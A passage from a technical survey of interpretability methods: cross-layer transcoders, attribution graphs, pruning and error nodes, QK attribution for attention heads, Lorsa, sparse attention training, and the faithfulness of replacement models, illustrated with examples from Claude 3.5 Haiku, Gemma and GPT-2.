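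Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts for this test from a random sample of text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Dropping the confident predictions makes the test harder, since those tokens are probably the easiest to match, though dropping the model's mistakes may make it easier. Agreement on ordinary text may therefore differ from the 50% measured here, and could be higher.

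Accumulating errors cause part of the difficulty. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer after the first receives a residual stream that earlier layers' errors have already changed.

### The local replacement model

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and then make three changes to the replacement model:

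1. They hold every attention weight at its value from the original run.
2. They do the same with the scales that normalisation uses.
3. At each layer and token position, they add the error $\varepsilon^\ell=y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ as a constant.

The local model now reproduces the original exactly on this prompt. The first layer receives the same input as in the original model, so the same features are active, and adding the error to their output gives the true MLP output. The attention heads also produce the same output, because their inputs and attention weights are the same. The next layer therefore receives the correct input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

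This agreement is not evidence that the features are good. A dictionary whose features never activated would produce the same agreement, because the errors would then contain the entire output of every MLP. A graph is informative only to the extent that features, rather than errors, account for the output.

The two models can also respond differently to a change in the input or in a feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond. They treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

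### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes. Each feature node stands for a feature that is active at a particular position. Embedding nodes stand for the prompt's tokens, and output nodes stand for likely next tokens. Error nodes stand for the constants $\varepsilon^\ell$. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the CLT explains where the errors come from. In the *circuit-tracer* library, Hanna and colleagues include the ten most likely output tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

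Edges work as they do between ordinary transcoder features, except that a feature $s$ writes a separate vector $a_s d_s^\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, where $d_s^\ell$ is its decoder vector for that layer. Let $J_\ell$ be the matrix that adds up all the linear routes, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, from layer $\ell$ at the position of $s$ to the input of a later feature $t$. If $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, then

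$$w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}e_t^\top J_\ell\,d_s^\ell,\qquad A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The sum stops before layer $\ell_t$ because $t$ reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP output is added. For an error or embedding node, the node's own vector replaces $a_s d_s^\ell$.

Everything in the stream at layer $\ell_t$ came from some feature, token or error, and it arrived by a linear route. The value of $t$ before JumpReLU, called its pre-activation, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

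$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

(If the CLT has bias terms, they add a constant.) Suppose that two features with activations 2.0 and 0.5 feed into $t$ with virtual weights 1.5 and −1, and that an error node contributes 0.3. Then

$$h_t=2.0\times1.5+0.5\times(-1)+0.3=3.0-0.5+0.3=2.8 .$$

The weight of 1.5 can be the sum of contributions from several layers. For instance, the first feature's decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and 4 might contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

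This accounting is exact for the pre-activation, but JumpReLU is applied afterwards. If feature $t$ has a threshold of 1.5, its pre-activation of 2.8 passes through unchanged. Halving the first feature lowers the pre-activation by 1.5, to 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by the full 2.8. An edge therefore correctly predicts how a change affects a feature's activation only while the feature's pre-activation stays above its threshold.

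The sum also limits what a feature can compute in one step. Suppose a feature receives separate contributions from two digits, $u(x)$ and $v(y)$. Its pre-activation is $h(x,y)=u(x)+v(y)$, so

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

If a feature computed directly from the two digits is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5". Ameisen and colleagues found that the CLT for Haiku uses intermediate "lookup table" features instead. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one of these detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5.

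A single backward pass gives the weight of every edge into $t$. The pass starts from the encoder vector of $t$ and runs back through the original model, with the attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs held constant. The whole graph takes one backward pass for each feature and output node, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and work back only from the most influential nodes.

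### Pruning by influence on the output

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the numerical example, 3.0, −0.5 and 0.3 become 0.79, 0.13 and 0.08. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

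$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If there are several possible output tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose $t$ supplies half of the rescaled input to the output, and the feature that contributed 3.0 affects the output only through $t$. That feature's influence is then $0.5\times0.79\approx0.39$.

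The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then recalculates the influence of the remaining nodes and keeps the edges that carry 98% of it. Pruning at these thresholds typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and it reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

Because of the absolute values, contributions of +10 and −10 to the same node both rank highly even though they cancel. This seems right, since removing either one would have a large effect. Less desirably, the algorithm calculates every node's influence before it drops any of them, so it can overestimate some nodes' influence, an error that Ge and colleagues' hierarchical attribution avoids.

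### How much the error nodes hide

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In a chain with three edges where 10% of the input at each step comes from an error, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is only $0.9^3\approx0.73$.

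The difference explains much of the advantage of CLTs. On a prompt from a patent document, the graphs had these scores:

| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain nearly the same share of each step, but the CLT's paths have fewer steps. Raising each share to the average path length from the earlier example gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the other transcoder, close to the actual scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match may be partly luck.

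Pruned nodes also count as errors in these scores. For an acronym prompt, the trade-off between size and completeness was as follows.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Sometimes error nodes hide what caused a model's output. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The CLT had probably seen little text of this kind in training. This matters for safety research because unusual inputs are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

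### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many nodes play nearly the same role, so Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand into "supernodes". In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they differ in the contexts or capitalisation of the word they respond to. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features feed the same later nodes.

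Groups are needed partly because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had more specific features. A group made for one prompt may therefore contain the wrong features for another, even if the model does the same thing on both.

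Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form groups automatically, for instance by clustering decoder vectors, but no method worked for all the cases they wanted to describe. The final diagrams therefore depend on a researcher's judgement about which features belong together and which to leave out. The diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams explain.

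### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using the 30-million-feature CLT. One of the paper's prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

As in Gemma-2-2B, the graph contains both a two-step route through Texas and a direct shortcut. Features for Dallas activate a group of Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The shortcut runs from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

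To test this on the original model, Lindsey and colleagues first labelled and grouped the features, then multiplied the activations in one group by a negative number and measured the effect on the other groups and on the answer. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

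The method guarantees some of these effects. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose an intervention layer and hold all MLP outputs up to that layer at their altered values. Only the layers after it can change in response. Before that layer, the change in other features follows directly from the virtual weights that produced the graph, so it agrees with the graph by construction. Only the effects on later features and on the final answer therefore test the graph.

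The most convincing experiment swaps one state's features for another's. Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the later layers must be able to combine a state with a request for its capital. In further swaps, features for places that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation before the answer changed.

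The swap does not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The researchers also chose the strength of each intervention, and setting features to negative values or strongly activating new ones takes the model outside its normal range. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two-step route exists than that the graph gives its exact share correctly.

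Interventions on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B had similar effects. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) inhibited the Texas features on a similar prompt, using the Neuronpedia website, and got "Albany", the capital of New York. Inhibiting the "capital" features gave "Texas", and adding a California feature gave "Sacramento".

Most graphs are less clear than this one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. In some of the other cases, the important step is determining which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't explain because it treats attention patterns as fixed. In others, it matters that a feature is inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer"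 features, so the model can answer confidently in part because the "can't answer" features are off. A graph of active features omits them unless a researcher adds them, for example after comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented name.

### Open tools and released transcoders

Anthropic and Decode Research, the group that runs Neuronpedia, released open-source tools for drawing these graphs. On the Neuronpedia website, anyone can generate a graph, group its features and test them with interventions. In August 2025 the site limited prompts to 64 tokens. The *circuit-tracer* library does the same work on a user's own computer. Its January 2026 version works with any language model in the Transformers library, as Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The user has to supply transcoders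 for the model and a short description of how the model's parts are named.

Researchers have released CLTs for only a few models, most of them small. The library's documentation, by Hanna and colleagues, lists two for Gemma-2-2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and one each for Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Hansen points to another set that the company BluelightAI released for Qwen3 models. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For larger models, users mostly have to rely on PLTs, which are available for Qwen3 models up to 14B and Gemma 3 models up to 27B.

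CLTs are scarce because they are large. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one, so a CLT for a 16-layer model needs 136 decoder matrices, while a set of PLTs needs 16. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. This CLT has about 18 billion decoder weights and 2 billion encoder weights, while the model itself has just over 1 billion parameters.

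Training this CLT on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 136 H100-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,800 for one with 5 million features on Gemma-2-9B, trained on three times as many tokens. Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computation. In their joint study with researchers from four other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the activations for a billion tokens from all layers of Llama 3.2 1B would take more than 130 terabytes. Draye and colleagues used fewer tokens and compressed the activations to about 4 terabytes, which lost some precision. For Gemma Scope 2, which also includes SAEs and PLTs, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

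Once the transcoders are trained, generating a graph takes little compute. The *circuit-tracer* library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only as needed, so it uses about as much GPU memory as the model alone. It can generate graphs for Gemma-2-2B on the 15 GB GPUs that Google Colab offers for free. By default, the library limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes, because the table of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. It takes a researcher much longer to read the features, group them and test the result than to generate the graph.

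The joint study also compared different transcoders on GPT-2. CLTs had better replacement scores than PLTs with about the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic, so PLTs remain a reasonable choice for a group with a small budget. Two other results bear on how to train the transcoders:

- A given number of nodes explains more if researchers train a less sparse dictionary and then prune its graph. Lindsey and colleagues recommend allowing about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have.
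- Further training to match the model's predictions made the replacement model's output more accurate, lowering its divergence from the original from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Accurate predictions and traceable ones are therefore separate goals.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an independent replication, uses CLTs to examine how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a task similar to one Dunefsky and colleagues studied with ordinary transcoders. Some CLT features were active only when the year ended in a number near 11, and they promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. But another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task, and we can't tell from the graph alone whether it is a quirk of GPT-2 or a product of the CLT.

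In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with nodes for both attention and MLP features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) uses the Dallas prompt as an example again, this time with nodes that indicate why the model moved information from one word to another.

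## Explaining where attention looks

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph has a direct edge from the "B" in the options to the answer. A model that wrongly chose A could have had the same kind of edge from "A", so the graph leaves out how Haiku picked B.

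In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why heads attend where they do and to identify which heads carry each edge, neither of which these graphs show.

### Why attention is harder to decompose than an MLP

The input to a transcoder feature is a sum with one term for each earlier feature. An attention score is a product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another, so it has one term for each pair of features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions.

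The softmax then makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 2 and 0, which become attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position with a score of 4 would cut the first position's weight to 0.12, even though its score is still 2. To explain why a head attended to one word, we may therefore need to explain why it didn't attend to others. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher. Studying one pair of positions at a time would not reveal such a rule.

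Heads are also unreliable units of analysis, because one head can perform several unrelated functions and a single function may be spread across heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues use the fact that the score, before the softmax, is linear in each of its two inputs. They write the residual stream at the query position and the key position as sums of SAE features:

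$$h_q=\sum_i a_i d_i+b+\varepsilon,\qquad h_k=\sum_j a'_j d_j+b+\varepsilon'.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are feature activations, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are feature directions, $b$ is the SAE's bias, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are reconstruction errors. Multiplying out the score gives

$$\frac{h_q^\top W_{QK}\,h_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a'_j\,\frac{d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}+\text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

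Each term in the sum is the QK attribution of one pair of features. These attributions, together with the bias and error terms, add up exactly to the score.

Suppose a head at the word "Aunt" scores the earlier word "Sally". Two features are active at each word, with their activations shown in brackets. If the weights for the four feature pairs are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the attributions are as follows.

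| Query feature | Key: first name (2) | Key: name of an aunt (3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a name (1) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Current word is "Aunt" (2) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

The entry of 3.0, for instance, is $2\times3\times0.5$. It depends on both features, so removing either one eliminates it. Removing the "Aunt" feature lowers the score by 3.4 and removing the "name of an aunt" feature lowers it by 3.6, but removing both lowers it by only 4.0.

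Suppose the text also mentions Bob, whose name activates "first name" as strongly as Sally's but doesn't activate "name of an aunt". Bob's score is 2.4. If these are the only two positions, Sally gets 97% of the attention. The first column of the table is the same for both names, so the difference in attention comes entirely from the second column.

The same reasoning applies to the bias terms. Leaving normalisation aside, a query feature multiplied by the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score and cancels in the softmax. The query-side bias multiplied by a key feature does not cancel, so it makes the head attend more to certain words, whatever the current word is.

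Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text, so the attention score depends partly on information that is not in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues derive their formula for attention without this rotation but expect the approach to extend to it.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

An edge between two transcoder features adds up the contributions of every route through the attention heads between them. If four attention layers with 12 heads each lie between the features, then at each layer the signal can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer, which gives $13^4=28{,}561$ routes.

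Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads in a layer can still share an edge, but no edge runs through a chain of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, which they call its head loading, is

$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\right)\alpha^{h}_{ts},$$

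where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' decoder directions and $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight. A researcher can find the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and then read their QK attributions.

The drawback is that edges through an MLP are nonlinear again, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues also tried SAEs on attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers. With both, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

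### What the attributions revealed in Haiku

One test case is induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older graph showed only that "Sally" had been copied. QK attributions show that heads at "Sally" first look for a title before a name and copy the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles.

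To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only from the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

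In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carry the edge from "B" respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. They attend to correct answers by default, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model computes those features, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

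The most surprising result came from asking Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Kamath and colleagues found that two sets of heads compare the colour and the fruit directly. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated colour, as one might expect. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. Each set then writes features that lead to "Yes" or "No".

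The older kind of graph would have missed this mechanism because the features on "banana" that feed into the two answers are similar and mostly generic. The main difference is in which heads carry them. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums in prompts such as "18+5=23?", so they are not specific to colours.

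These experiments are good evidence for the mechanisms on the prompts tested. However, the method explains individual attention scores, not how they compete. It gives attributions for every position, including negative attributions, but researchers still have to search by hand for those that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

### What heads do on other text

A head's role on one prompt can be a poor guide to what it does in general. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text, and used it to re-examine the head that picks multiple-choice answers. None of the head's top examples were multiple-choice questions. It also helps classify sentiment and follow dialogue, using different features for each task. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, finding content that the model has marked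 as relevant to what it is about to output, but they are not fully convinced.

Another head in Haiku has three functions. It helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three functions.

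A neuron writes to only one direction, so if it has three meanings, later layers can tell them apart only by also using other neurons. Because a head can write to many directions, later layers can distinguish its three jobs without superposition. Luger and colleagues do not know whether this head works that way.

Even in this clean case, QK attributions give an incomplete rule. They pair a feature for "1" with features for three-digit endings, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 open models, where researchers can look for similar cases.

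### Learning attention features

If heads are the wrong units, the simplest way to try to learn better ones is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer. With attention weights fixed, a feature's input is a sum over heads and source positions, so one can easily see which words it came from. One can then repeat the calculation for features at those words, tracing the computation back through earlier attention layers until reaching an MLP.

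In 2024, researchers used such SAEs to study GPT-2 small on prompts in which John and Mary go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that the model uses a signal about position to avoid repeating "John". The SAE features suggested that the signal is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When the other prompts had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", about 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", about 43% remained.

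Attention-output SAEs take the attention pattern as given, so they cannot explain how it arises. Many of their features are also dead, meaning they never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B vary along relatively few directions, and that SAEs trained on activations with this property have more dead features.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried a multi-token transcoder, whose features include the movement of information between positions. Each feature reads from the source position, moves information through a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes at the destination. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also more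 often connected seemingly unrelated words. This is evidence of attention superposition, though a less flexible model would probably fit somewhat worse even without superposition. Jermyn and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Multi-token transcoders still borrow their attention patterns from the original model. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learns its own. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The activation of head $h$ at position $i$ is

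$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\left(w_v^h\cdot x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the layer's input at position $j$, $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight and $w_v^h$ is the direction the head reads. The layer's output is the sum of $z_i^h w_o^h$ over the $K$ heads with the largest activations, where $w_o^h$ is the direction head $h$ writes to. Training minimises the difference from the original layer's output.

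| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |

The main compromise, shown in the last row, is that groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. A separate full-sized circuit for every head would take too many parameters, and performance dropped when He and colleagues made the circuits smaller. Heads in a group can move different information, but they always attend to the same positions.

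He and colleagues used a language model to describe Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia, then scored the descriptions. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. By this measure, Lorsa is about as interpretable as an SAE, and it also offers an account of which tokens each head attends to.

For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama move the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Each head is simple, but it is hard to say why the model would split the task this way.

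Most Lorsa heads never activate. In early attempts, He and colleagues did not find Lorsa heads whose outputs shape the queries or keys of later ones. Their group, OpenMOSS, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. In the graphs that Lin and colleagues describe for Qwen3-1.7B, each Lorsa node comes with the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention.

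Luger and colleagues note a weakness that Lorsa shares with attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders. All three learn units that each write to a single direction, so they must split a head that copies any word into many units. For example, one Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for "you". Transcoders similarly break a general computation into narrow pieces.

### Is attention superposition real?

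He et al. found that about 25% of Lorsa heads draw on several original heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, finds that its attention components usually span several heads too. Yet in May 2026, Luger et al. wrote that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an example. Luger and colleagues require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear from several together. The Lorsa head for "you" comes almost equally from two heads in Pythia, but both are recognisable induction heads, so it does not qualify. There is good evidence that multiple heads contribute to the same behaviour, but it is less clear how often this would hide the behaviour from someone who studies heads one at a time.

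### Dictionaries for queries and keys

Another approach, from 2024, learns features for the QK circuit itself. It trains one dictionary for queries and one for keys to reproduce the attention pattern. Reconstructing the queries and keys accurately would also preserve differences between very low scores, which disappear in the softmax. The method then learns a mask that removes as many query-key feature pairs as possible. In three layers of GPT-2 small, the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million possible pairs, and the dictionaries still reproduced the patterns well. But 80 to 95% of the dictionary features died during training, and many of the remaining ones were hard to interpret.

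Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version, "QK diagonalization", in which each query feature can interact with only one key feature. They could not reproduce attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about 1,000 induction features, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that features with a single direction on each side are too simple for this task.

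Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, provide some support for this suspicion. They start with a property that might matter to a head, such as the category of a word, and compare keys that match the query on this property with keys that do not:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\!\left[q k^\top\mid\text{match}\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[q k^\top\mid\text{no match}\right].$$

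If everything else is equal on average, only the chosen property contributes to the difference. The top singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give the directions that represent that property in the queries and keys, without any dictionary.

In Llama 3.1-8B, categories such as fruits and animals took one direction each, but other properties took more. Lee and colleagues gave the model lists of objects in boxes and asked which box held a given object. Some heads found the box partly by its place in the list, which usually took two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping both components between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping only one component moved less.

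Researchers can also use this method to measure how much of a score the chosen properties leave unexplained. Its main limitation is that they have to know which properties to look for, whereas dictionary learning is supposed to discover them.

### Training attention to be sparse

One can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tune an existing model with a gate on every query-key pair:

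$$\mathrm{out}_i=\sum_j G_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad G_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\!\left(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\right).$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the usual attention weight, $v_j$ is the information at position $j$, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Each gate is open (1) or closed (0). Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target.

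| | GPT-2 (124M) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Gates open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The targets allow a small decline in performance, with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 2% higher for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. The sparse OLMo also kept most of the original's performance on a range of benchmarks.

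To test whether this simplifies attribution graphs, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned graphs. Accounting for 90% of the attribution carried by an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing these attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours because closed gates carry nothing. Training such transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute, so this result covers only GPT-2, a small model.

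For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. The keys of these five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and their queries on features for bracketed words. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of antonyms in Haiku. However, Kamath and colleagues made Haiku give synonyms of "small" instead by suppressing "opposite" features on the query side.

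Positions still compete for attention when the gates are sparse. The model applies each gate after the softmax, so a word behind a closed gate contributes no information but still lowers the attention weights on other words. Explaining the size of the remaining weights can therefore require looking at words that have no edge in the graph.

A sparse model may also work differently from the original, even if it makes nearly the same predictions. Draye and colleagues illustrate this with two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One spreads its attention across almost all the tokens. The other, trained with the sparsity penalty, attends first to the digits it needs to add and then to the carried digit, if there is one. The second is much easier to understand, but it does not explain how the first one adds.

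## Whether the sparse replacement computes as the model does

As with a retrained model, a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs on ordinary text but reach them by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement produces its outputs by the same steps as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which return the same list by different steps.

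SAEs carry less of this risk because they only describe what an activation contains. Poorly chosen SAE features make a model hard to understand, but a transcoder can clearly describe a computation that the model never performs. Training limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model, because it has to produce the right output for its layer after a single nonlinear step. Olah notes that two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data could still compute a different function from the model and fail on unfamiliar text.

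A replacement can also match the model's activations closely while computing them differently. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse adapters to imitate a reasoning model, then built mixed models in which adapters replaced only some of the layers. Without one term of the training loss, the adapters' hidden states stayed close to the original model's, but the mixed models' predictions moved much further from the original's. This is probably because the later adapters had learned to correct errors from the earlier ones, so they no longer computed the same function as the layers they replaced.

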